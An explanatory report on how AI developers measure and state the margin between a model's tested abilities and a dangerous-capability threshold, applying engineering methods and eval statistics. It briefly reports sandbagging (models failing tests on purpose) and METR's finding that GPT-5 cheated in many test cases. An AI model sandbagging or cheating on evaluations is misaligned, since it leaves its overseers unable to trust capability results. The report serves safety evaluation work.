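# Measuring and reporting how far an AI model is from a dangerous-capability threshold

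## What a margin to a threshold is, and what makes it uncertain

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test new models for dangerous abilities. Each of these three has published a safety framework that names the abilities the company worries about, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets in advance how much of each ability a model may have before the company must add safeguards or stop. That limit is called a capability threshold, and the margin is the distance between it and the model's measured level. If the margin is wide, the company can continue with its existing safeguards, but if it is narrow, the company has to ask whether its measurement is good enough to show which side of the threshold the model is on.

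### Capability thresholds and failure thresholds

A threshold could in principle be a limit on harm itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this a risk threshold, a cap on how likely and how severe a harm may be. They regard it as the ideal, but nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably for AI. At the other extreme a regulator can count the computation that went into training a model, as the EU's AI Act does when it singles out models above 10^25 arithmetic operations. That number is easy to obtain and a very imperfect guide to danger. Ability is a better guide than computation and easier to measure than risk. Capability thresholds have accordingly become the most common type in developers' frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). (The Forum is an industry body of AI developers.)

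For biology, a typical threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to create and deploy a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) uses roughly this wording for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. OpenAI's highest cyber level, Critical, is more specific. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines two ways for a model to reach it. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them, all without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking such targets when a person supplies only the broad goal. For AI research, the concern is the speed of progress. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described AI that would "compress two years of 2018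 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

All these examples concern what a model can do, whereas a failure threshold is the highest rate of a harmful or unreliable behaviour that a developer accepts. If a company lets an AI agent manage customers' files and tolerates one unauthorised deletion in 10,000 tasks, that rate is the failure threshold, and a measured rate of one in 50,000 leaves a margin. Older industries already have numerical limits of this kind. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. They wrote in 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood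 and severity of harm they would accept.

A measurement of ability cannot replace a measurement of behaviour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. A model that is very good at hacking may almost never misuse that skill, while a much weaker model may delete files every day.

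### Why developers rely on proxy tests

Developers use proxy tests when they cannot test a dangerous act directly. For example, they cannot give an amateur an AI model and see whether the amateur makes a bioweapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses this example to explain that testers can instead check whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen.

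Some proxies resemble the harmful act much more closely than others. Testers can run a set of science questions quickly, but the answers give limited insight. The Frontier Model Forum describes tests for a specific "bottleneck", a skill such as laboratory work that experts think novices lack and would need to make a weapon. It also describes simulations in which novices attempt the core steps of a threat scenario with and without the model, to compare success rates. These take longer and need more people. In cybersecurity, the usual proxy is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Forum concedes that such exercises reflect limited aspects of real attacks.

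Evaluators still have to infer real-world risk from a proxy score. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies the step from demonstrated ability to estimated risk as the primary gap in the evidence. Evaluations generally test one tool at a time, whereas a real project might combine several AI systems. The report finds it unclear whether the results underestimate or overestimate the risk.

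### The margin and its units

Once someone has placed the threshold on a test's numerical scale, the margin is T − s, where T is the threshold and s is the model's score. Because the score is only an estimate, a careful tester also calculates an upper confidence bound, U, using a method that, in repeated sampling, gives a bound above the true value a stated share of the time. The bounded margin, T − U, is the distance to the threshold from this pessimistic estimate instead of the best estimate.

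The difference between the margin and the bounded margin can be large. The research organisation Epoch AI scores models on a general index of capability, and gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.99 points, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If a hypothetical threshold were set at 160, the model's margin would be 6.01 points and its bounded margin, measured from the upper end of the interval, would be 1.62. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with a score of 152.03 and an upper end of 156.95, would have a margin of 7.97 and a bounded margin of 3.05. Accounting for uncertainty in the score reduces both models' margins by more than half.

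Index points mean little to an outsider, but developers can also state the margin in other units. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and the threshold might lie at four times the effective compute of the present model. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If a model has a horizon of four hours and the threshold is 32 hours, the model is three doublings short. Horizons much longer than the test tasks are hard to measure. According to its progress report for February (METR, 2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, based its original time-horizon figures mostly on tasks that took people eight hours or less, and such tasks cannot separate a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 40-hour horizon. Developers can also give the margin in calendar time, as the number of months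 before a model is likely to cross the threshold. This is probably the most useful unit for whoever has to get the safeguards ready.

Converting any of these measures into another requires a further assumption. To convert the 6.01 points above into months, we need a rate of progress. At 15 points a year the margin is about five months, and at 10 points a year it is about seven. To convert effective compute into points, we need a curve that relates the two for the ability in question, and the curve for general ability may not help predict the curve for virology.

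Margins measured in different units can diverge. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. One of the drawbacks he acknowledged, reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, is that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity. A model's margin in perplexity could therefore stay the same while its margin in hours disappeared.

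### Four sources of uncertainty

A stated margin can be wrong because of sampling error, the elicitation gap, doubt about where the threshold lies on the test scale, or change after the measurement.

Sampling error arises because a test includes only a sample of the tasks that testers could have set. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that if a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, one can expect a similar result on other questions from the same set. The usual 95% interval around that score runs from about 50% to 70% with 100 questions, and from about 55% to 65% with 400. More testing of the same kind reduces sampling error, but not the other sources of uncertainty.

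Elicitation means using prompts, tools, computing time or further training to draw out everything a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the test showed and what a capable user could get from the same model. Barnett and Thiergart give an example. In the first results from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. A developer with a threshold at 50%, relying on the first result, would have reported a margin of 45 points for a model that was already past the threshold. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes more generally that a claim about ability that doesn't explain how the testers elicited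 it is a claim about one testing configuration.

Even if the model's score were measured perfectly, it could still be unclear where the threshold falls on the scale. The Frontier Model Forum counts this among the hardest parts of an assessment. Developers sometimes place the threshold at the performance of a human expert, which assumes that a novice who still performs well below that level with the model's help poses no unacceptable risk. The wording of a threshold can also be ambiguous. Anthropic found that readers could take its phrase about compressing two years of progress to mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and it clarified the definition in version 3.1 of its policy. If computing power were the constraint, researchers could become twice as productive while progress sped up by much less. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled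 Cyber Threats* (2026) observes that companies often don't make clear whether their cyber thresholds refer to the model alone or to the model as used by a particular kind of person, and a novice and an expert will get very different results from the same model.

The last source of uncertainty is time. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A 40-point margin in August would not have covered that 49-point increase. Existing models also improve, in effect, as users find better prompts and tools after release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers leave room for such improvements or give their results an expiry date.

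On balance, an uncorrected margin is more likely to be too wide than too narrow, because these errors do not cancel out. Sampling error and uncertainty about the threshold can shift the margin in either direction. But weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and later techniques and versions mostly add capability. Some faults do make the margin too narrow, such as test questions leaking into the training data and inflating the score.

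### Showing an ability and ruling one out

A model that completes a task has at least the ability the task requires. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not find a way to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds.

Bayes' rule quantifies the asymmetry between passing and failing a test. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the model has the ability, and d the chance that the test would reveal the ability if the model had it. Assume that a model without the ability never passes. After a failed test, the chance that the model has the ability is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). If p is 50%, failing a test with d = 0.9 lowers the chance to 9%, while failing one with d = 0.5 lowers it only to 33%. Passing raises it to 100% in both cases. How much a failure lowers the chance therefore depends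 on d, and nobody knows d for a frontier model because, as Barnett and Thiergart stress, there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit.

A rule-out is a claim, backed by evidence, that a model is below a threshold. In its strongest form, Barnett and Thiergart's argument would make every rule-out impossible, but they grant an exception for human misuse, where testers need only be better at elicitation than the people they are guarding against. That is feasible if those people are amateurs, but may not be if they work for a state with large resources. If the danger is a model that acts on its own, the model might use abilities that no tester found. How far a rule-out can be trusted therefore depends on whether the threshold concerns amateurs, states or the model itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports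 that there is no consensus on how far risk decisions can rest on capability assessments.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works through the argument that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. For a failed test to support that argument, the template asks for a written record of the elicitation, with transcripts of individual runs, and for independent review of it. Testers can also train the model further on the task and see whether it still fails. That helps, but the model might have done better with better demonstrations to learn from, so the template also uses conservative thresholds to allow for this. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) similarly recommends treating results as lower bounds on the model's capability and keeping a conservative margin.

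A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When METR tested GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning and judged sandbagging unlikely (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review also found many cases of the model cheating, so successes need checking too before they are counted as proof of ability.

Experts can disagree about whether a rule-out has met the standard. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as "very low". METR's original review (2026), since updated, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. That finding leaves open whether the models are dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that weak tests create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden ability exists.

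A developer can also decline to say whether a model has reached a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new controls. After more evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold.

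### The cost of each error

A developer that fails to notice its model has crossed a threshold gives a dangerous capability to its users, and perhaps to anyone who steals the model, without the safeguards it had judged necessary. Barnett and Thiergart note that if the concern is loss of control over the model, the harm could occur during training or internal use, before any test for release.

Safeguards that a model does not need take money and time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computational overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that its requirements slow releases, and mentions paused training and a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that the company held back. These measures may have been necessary, but they give an idea of how much money and time unnecessary ones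 would waste.

The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may err towards further assessment, because missing a harmful capability has graver consequences than running extra tests. Extra tests are a small burden compared with a delayed release, but the decision to impose safeguards is more closely balanced. Let L be the harm from a missed crossing and C the harm from needless safeguards, and assume for simplicity that the safeguards work. Imposing them is then the better choice once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds C / (C + L). If a missed crossing is 99 times as harmful, safeguards are justified above a probability of 1%, long before the best estimate reaches the threshold. There are no agreed values for C and L. The developer bears most of C, while much of L would fall on other people, so the developer has a reason to interpret its own margin optimistically.

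## How engineers set margins when measurements are uncertain

Engineers often have to decide whether a cable, a water sample, a warhead or a reactor is on the safe side of a limit when they cannot measure it exactly. Four of their methods are the factor of safety, the guard band, the quantification of margins and uncertainties, and the 95/95 rule. Each relies on facts about the object, such as how it breaks or how quickly it changes, and only some of those facts hold for AI models.

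### The factor of safety

The factor of safety is a structure's strength divided by the load it has to carry. A cable that breaks at 40 kilonewtons and carries 20 has a factor of 2. The designer chooses the required factor beforehand, large enough to cover whatever the calculation leaves out, including weak batches of steel, wear and careless use.

Two cables with the same safety factor can have very different chances of breaking. Suppose a cable's strength averages 40 and its load averages 20, and the two vary independently and follow normal distributions with standard deviations (a measure of spread) of 4 and 3. The gap between them then averages 20 with a standard deviation of 5, and the load exceeds the strength about once in 32,000 cases. If both spreads double, the safety factor is still 2, but the load exceeds the strength about once in 44 cases.

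For an AI model, the equivalent of a safety factor is the threshold divided by the model's measured level. If the threshold is a time horizon of 32 hours and the model's is four hours, the factor is 8. This ratio is meaningful because zero hours means no time at all. A general capability index has an arbitrary zero, which makes the factor arbitrary too. For example, a threshold of 160 divided by Gemini 3 Pro's score of 153.99 gives 1.04. Subtracting 100 from the threshold and every score would raise the factor to 1.11 without changing anything about the models.

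The larger difficulty is that a factor of safety assumes a known failure mechanism. Engineers can pull sample cables until they snap, and they have long records of how cables fail in use, but nobody can raise a model's ability step by step until it causes a catastrophe. The level at which harm begins also depends on external factors, such as who is trying to cause it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds often neglect these factors and mostly capture the possibility of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests, as an example, setting a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. That is in effect a factor of 2, and there is no record of past failures to show whether 2 is generous or far too small.

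### Guard bands in measurement standards

A guard band is a strip beside a limit within which a measurement does not count as a pass. The standard guidance, known as JCGM 106, appears in OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). (OIML is the International Organization of Legal Metrology, which works to harmonise countries' rules on measurement.)

Suppose waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre, and the laboratory's measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, called the standard uncertainty, u. Without a guard band, the laboratory passes every sample that measures 10 or less, and a sample that measures exactly 10 has a 50% chance of being over the limit. A guard band is commonly 2u wide, which lowers the acceptance limit from 10 to 9. If the errors follow a normal curve, a sample that measures 9 has a 2.3% chance of being over 10, and samples with lower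 readings have a smaller chance.

The margin can also go above the limit, as it does when police want to be sure that a motorist was speeding before they issue a ticket. In OIML's example, a radar with a relative uncertainty of 2% has to show about 107 km/h before an officer can be 99.9% sure that the driver exceeded 100 km/h. A developer follows the same rule if it adds safeguards only after a test shows that its model has clearly crossed the threshold. If it instead adds them unless the test shows that the model is clearly below the threshold, it puts the margin below the limit, as in the waste water example.

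OIML treats where to set the acceptance limit as a matter of policy, because it depends on the consequences of each kind of wrong decision. In the earlier example, where a missed crossing was 99 times as harmful as needless safeguards, the developer could tolerate a 1% chance that the model was over the threshold. If measurement errors are normally distributed, that requires a band about 2.33u wide.

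A guard band turns the bounded margin into a decision rule under which the model passes only if its score plus the width of the band is no higher than the threshold. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), which concerns the approval of manufacturing processes, shows that a process exactly at a fixed limit passes about half the time even when the sample is large. A band proportional to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, controls this risk. A developer that needs a band of ten points with 100 test questions would therefore need about five points with 400.

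However, OIML's procedure applies only if the item has a single measurable property with "an essentially unique true value" and the limit applies to that same property. The laboratory must also have corrected its result for every significant systematic error it knows of.

A water sample has one mercury concentration, whichever competent laboratory measures it, but an AI model's ability has no single value until someone specifies the tools, the number of attempts and the budget. GPT-4 Turbo's score on software flaws, for example, rose from 5% to 71% with better tools. This difference is a systematic error, and an uncertainty band calculated from the number of questions does not correct it.

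The threshold and the test also often use different scales. Developers usually write thresholds in words, such as giving significant help to a novice, while a test produces a percentage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' thresholds also differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* adds that most frameworks compare a new model with existing AI systems instead of with what people can do without AI, so the limit rises whenever the industry's models improve. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with mature safety-critical industries, most of which judge a system against a stable baseline.

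### Margin divided by uncertainty

Nuclear weapons engineers have a problem more like that of AI testers, because they cannot test the event that matters. Each year the three US weapons laboratories must assess warheads without exploding any. *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of a 2009 review by the US National Academies, examines the laboratories' method, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The National Academies say the laboratories adopted it in 2001.

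QMU starts with a quantity that must exceed some minimum for the weapon to work. For example, the first stage of the warhead must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin, M, is the best estimate of the energy released minus the best estimate of the minimum needed. The uncertainty, U (not the upper confidence bound of the previous section), is the sum of how far the true energy might be below its estimate and how far the true minimum might be above its estimate.

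Suppose the estimated energy is 10 units, with an uncertainty of 1.2, and the estimated minimum is 7, with an uncertainty of 0.8. The margin M is 10 − 7 = 3, the combined uncertainty U is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and M/U is 1.5. Because the ratio is above 1, even the lowest credible energy, 8.8, exceeds the highest credible minimum, 7.8.

For a dangerous capability, the margin M is the threshold minus the score, since the model should stay below the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro's score was 6.01 points below the hypothetical threshold of 160, and its interval extended 4.39 points above the score. If U includes only that uncertainty, M/U is 1.37. If experts also thought the threshold should perhaps be up to 3 points lower, U would rise to 7.39 and M/U would fall to 0.81. QMU's main advantage over a guard band based on measurement error alone is that it also counts uncertainty about the threshold against the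 margin.

The National Academies explain that engineers can calculate a likelihood of failure from M/U only if they know the shape of the distributions behind U, which may be hard to establish. The laboratories had also not agreed whether U stood for one standard deviation or two. Assuming a normal curve for the difference between the energy and the minimum, the ratio of 1.5 above gives a chance of failure of about 7% if U is one standard deviation of that difference, and about 0.1% if it is two. If the distribution has a long tail, both figures could be much too low. The laboratories therefore look for a ratio well above 1.

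The review also distinguishes two situations that can both appear as "90%". In one, loose manufacturing makes one warhead in ten fail, so using two warheads raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. In the other, all the warheads are practically identical, and scientists are 90% confident that the design works. A second warhead then doesn't raise the chance of success, because either both work or both fail.

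Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is mostly like the second case. If there is a 10% chance that a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, there is a 10% chance that every copy can. Failure rates are closer to the first case. An agent that wrongly deletes a file in one task out of ten will usually behave properly on the next, and a second check may catch some of the errors. A report that gives only M/U, or only "90%", doesn't show which case applies.

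QMU works best on an object that changes slowly. Weapons designers can recalculate M/U as the gas in a warhead's bottle ages and replace the bottle before the ratio gets too low. They can also check their simulations against data from past underground explosions. Even with those data, the National Academies found no way to judge, without relying heavily on experts, whether a simulation's error on a new problem would resemble its earlier errors. AI developers have no comparable data on the catastrophes they want to prevent. The tools used with a released model can also improve within months, and a new version is a different object.

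The review nevertheless calls QMU "a sound and valuable framework", partly because it led the laboratories to quantify their uncertainties as well as their margins. It also says no set of formulas can replace expert judgement. For AI, QMU is probably most useful for making developers put a number on each source of doubt, though the ratio itself deserves less trust.

### The 95/95 rule in reactor safety

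If a pipe breaks and a nuclear reactor loses its cooling water, the metal tubes around the fuel heat up. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) gives one safety criterion for this accident, which is that the tubes' peak temperature must stay at or below 1,200 °C with a probability of at least 95%. Engineers run 59 computer simulations of the accident, drawing the size of the break, the state of the plant and other unknowns at random each time, and take the highest peak temperature as their bound.

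The engineers need at least 59 runs to be 95% confident that the hottest one reaches or exceeds q, the temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below. The chance that 59 independent runs all stay below q is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, so the chance that at least one reaches or exceeds it is about 95.2%. With 58 runs, the chance that all stay below q would be 5.1%, slightly above the 5% that 95% confidence allows. If the hottest of 59 runs reached 1,100 °C, the engineers could say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs stay at or below 1,100 °C, which is 100 degrees below the limit.

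Engineers can use this rule without knowing the shape of the temperature distribution, which is a large advantage over converting M/U into a probability. A higher standard takes more runs, and bounding the 99th percentile with 95% confidence takes 299, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). By the same arithmetic, if an AI agent completes 59 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%. To show a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the agent would need to complete about 30,000 tasks without a failure.

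Shockling, in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, tested the rule on more than 2,700 simulated accident results from Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer. He treated these results as the whole population, so he knew that the true 95th percentile was 1,771 °F. He then repeated the 59-run analysis 10,000 times. The average bound was 1,921 °F, about 150 degrees above the true value. When he used the fifth-highest of 181 runs, which also meets the 95/95 standard, the average excess fell to about 70 degrees. With either sample size, about 5% of the analyses gave a bound below the true value, but those underestimates were less severe with the larger sample.

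Critics object to how much the answer depends on luck. Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, warn that repeating the search for a limit has a non-negligible probability of producing a higher one. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) calls the method neither repeatable nor objective and proposes a sign test, which uses the number of runs that stay within the limit instead of the hottest run. Shockling would reply that a 5% rate of underestimates is what 95% confidence means. That is correct for an analysis done once, but an analyst who can repeat it may be tempted to keep the most convenient result. If a company did the 59-run analysis five times and published only the lowest bound, the chance of an underestimate would rise from about 5% to 22%. An AI developer that used the rule would need to fix the number of runs in advance and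 report all of them.

The rule also assumes representative sampling. Shockling stresses that the bound holds only for the accident, the range of conditions and the simulation that the engineers specified. To make a claim about accidents in January, for example, they must sample January temperatures. Because no simulation is perfect, they deliberately bias it towards higher temperatures.

Someone who wants to misuse an AI model will look for the worst possible conditions, whereas no one chooses the conditions of a reactor accident. Suppose one prompt in 100 gets a model to reveal a dangerous ability. A test with 59 random prompts would miss all of those prompts 55% of the time, but a user who tried 500 would find at least one 99% of the time. A test that found none would be good evidence about ordinary users but very weak evidence about that user. To test for misuse, testers need to search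 for the prompts that work best, and the 95/95 calculation does not apply to such a search because the prompts are no longer a random sample.

### Whether these methods suit AI testing

Engineers have applied this kind of discipline in full to at least one AI system. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) studied small models that use a smartphone's magnetic sensor to work out where a person is in a mine. They retested unchanged models 34 months after collecting the training data, using a newer phone carried by someone whose recordings were not used in training. They decided whether to use a system based on its 5% quantile, the level that all but the worst 5% of repeated trainings exceed. Over 299 trainings, the 5% quantile of the models' precision was 0.39, or 16.5 times chance level. Another set-up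 easily passed a test based on its average, but its 5% quantile was less than a tenth of chance level.

This is strong evidence that treating an AI test as a measurement can reveal risks that an average score doesn't show. But the mine was a favourable case, because the researchers knew the right answer at every location, they could train the same small model hundreds of times, and no user was trying to draw out a hidden ability. A company that spends months training one very large model has none of these advantages when it tests whether the model can help with weapons.

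Engineering methods for setting margins can be useful for AI even if AI doesn't meet all their assumptions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes risk measurement in engineering as linking a social judgement about acceptable harm to something measurable, then using probability to handle the uncertainty. It criticises AI safety benchmarks for treating safety as a fixed checklist of known dangers. Some engineering practices need little theory. For example, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* advises developers to collect a larger sample whenever a confidence interval overlaps the threshold, as a careful laboratory does when a reading falls inside the guard band.

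Ziosi and colleagues say that general-purpose AI can strain techniques that engineers developed for bounded, deterministic systems, which have known limits and respond to the same input in the same way. *Safe AI* (2022) argues that traditional safety engineering doesn't suit AI in safety-related uses. Its own proposal still centres on keeping uncertainty within acceptable levels and setting out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, so its criticism applies more to the older tools than to the aim of a quantified margin. A more practical danger is false precision. A developer could calculate a guard band from sampling error, which is easy to estimate, and present it as if it also covered weak elicitation and a badly placed threshold.

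The evidence here suggests that these methods work much better for failure rates in ordinary use than for dangerous capabilities. A developer can often measure failure rates directly by sampling real tasks and counting failures. For dangerous capabilities, a margin calculated from sampling error is only the minimum that could be adequate, and it has to be widened to account for other sources of uncertainty.

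A large uncertainty can make the guard band so wide that no model could pass, however weak. GPT-4 Turbo's two results were 66 points apart, and with a threshold at 50%, a guard band of that width would put the acceptance limit at minus 16%. A laboratory with an instrument that poor would replace it. For AI developers, the equivalent is testing with tools and effort close to those of the most capable user they are worried about, until the remaining gap is small enough for a guard band to cover.

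## Sampling error in test scores and time horizons

A developer can calculate sampling error from the test results alone, but not the error from weak elicitation or a badly placed threshold. On a small test, sampling error by itself can use up most of the margin between the model's score and the threshold.

### Calculating a bounded margin

Suppose a developer places a threshold at 50% on a set of hacking tasks and its model solves 12 of 40. The best estimate of the model's success rate is 30%, so the margin is 20 percentage points. To find the upper confidence bound, the developer works out how high the true rate could be given this score. A model with a true rate of 35% would solve 12 or fewer tasks about three times in ten, so 35% is consistent with the result. With a true rate of 44%, the chance of such a low score is only about 5%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 44%,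 and the bounded margin is about 6 points.

In symbols, the bound U is the value of p that solves

Σ (k = 0 to 12) C(40, k) p^k (1 − p)^(40 − k) = 0.05,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 40. Statisticians call this bound exact because it uses the true distribution of the number of successes. A larger test brings the bound closer to the score. If the model solved 120 of 400 tasks, its score would still be 30%, but the bound would be about 34% and the bounded margin about 16 points.

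Many evaluators use a shortcut based on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples roughly follow a normal curve. For a score of 30% on 40 items, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or 7.2 points, and adding 1.645 standard errors to the score gives an upper bound of 41.9%. The bounded margin is then about 8 points instead of 6.

The shortcut does worse when successes are rare. If a model's true success rate is 5%, it will fail all 40 tasks about 13% of the time. The standard error and the upper bound are then both zero, so the bound is too low about 13% of the time, when it should be too low at most 5% of the time.

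*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied standard statistical methods to language-model testing and recommended ways to report the noise in a score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) accepts the normal approximation for tests with thousands of examples, but found that it usually makes error bars far too small on smaller, specialised tests. The paper recommends other methods, including Bayesian ones, which start from a prior belief about the success rate and update it with the results. If the prior treats every rate as equally likely, 12 successes in 40 give an upper bound of about 43%, close to the exact answer. The choice of method matters more for tests of dangerous capabilities than for general tests with thousands of questions, because dangerous-capability tests are often small, as good tasks take experts a long time to write.

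### Zero successes and repeated attempts

When a model fails all n attempts, the arithmetic behind the 59 reactor simulations gives the exact 95% upper bound on its success rate, U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 20 failed attempts, U is 13.9%. If a developer reports only a success rate of zero, readers may not realize that the result is also compatible with one success in every eight attempts.

A per-attempt success rate can also understate what a persistent user can achieve. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. A tester who made only 20 attempts would see only failures 82% of the time. To be 95% confident that a user with 50 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, the tester would need about 2,900 failures in a row.

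These figures assume that repeated attempts at a task are independent, which is often untrue for AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems in METR's data. 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the 60% or so expected if runs were independent and METR's fitted curves were correct.

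An average success rate of 1% can mean that a model has a small chance of success on every task, or that it always succeeds on one task in 100 and never on the others. In the first case, a user who keeps trying will probably succeed at any task eventually. In the second, retrying a failed task doesn't help, but a user who can choose among tasks may find the one that works. A developer can't tell these cases apart from the average alone, but can if it makes several attempts at each task and records the results task by task.

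### Related tasks

Similar tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. For example, a model that can exploit one flaw in a web server can probably exploit three similar flaws in the same server. Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks from each source and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on tasks from the same source. This correlation ranges from 0, if tasks from one source are no more alike than other tasks, to 1, if they always have the same outcome. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives roughly how many independent tasks would be equally informative.

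In the 12-of-40 example, suppose the 40 tasks are ten groups of four, with ρ equal to one third. The design effect is 2, so the test gives about as much information as 20 independent tasks. The exact upper bound for 6 successes in 20 is about 51%, just above the threshold, so the bounded margin is no longer positive even though the score is still 20 points below the threshold.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how large this effect can be on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants of one problem. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer the problems and repeatedly drew tests of 100 from the results. The score's standard deviation between draws was 2.7 points when all 100 problems came from different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the ten-template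 case, an ordinary 95% interval, which ignored the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time. With ρ at 0.74, the design effect is about 7.7, so the 100 problems measured the score about as precisely as 13 independent ones would.

The loss was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole set. So the loss varies greatly between tests, and a developer can't assume that a standard correction will work.

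Miller, as Qiu summarises it, recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related tasks as a unit. This works if there are many groups, but a few groups provide too little information about how much groups differ. Qiu tried a similar method, which redraws whole groups at random, and its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. A tester can instead estimate ρ from earlier models' results on the same test. Using the results of ten programming systems, Qiu predicted the median increase in spread across 119 other systems to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. Individual systems varied much more. With two projects, the predicted spread was 1.27 times that of a random selection of tasks, while the middle half of the systems ranged from 1.13 to 1.37 times.

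This gives developers a good reason to keep task-level results from every model they test. However, Qiu points out that ρ is specific to each combination of model and test, so a new model may have a different value. The correction also did poorly when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which is often the score that matters for misuse because a user can keep trying. With ten templates, the widened intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time.

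### Extrapolating to rare failures

A popular model answers far more queries than any tester can send. If a tester sends 10,000 random queries and sees no harmful answer, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, 10 million queries from users would produce about 3,000 harmful answers. To check whether the failure rate is below a threshold much lower than 0.03%, the tester has to send more queries or extrapolate.

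Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), extrapolate from each test query's probability of causing a failure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a tester can calculate a very small chance of a specific answer without waiting for it to appear. The tester then fits an extreme-value distribution, which describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the sample's size, to the queries most likely to cause a failure.

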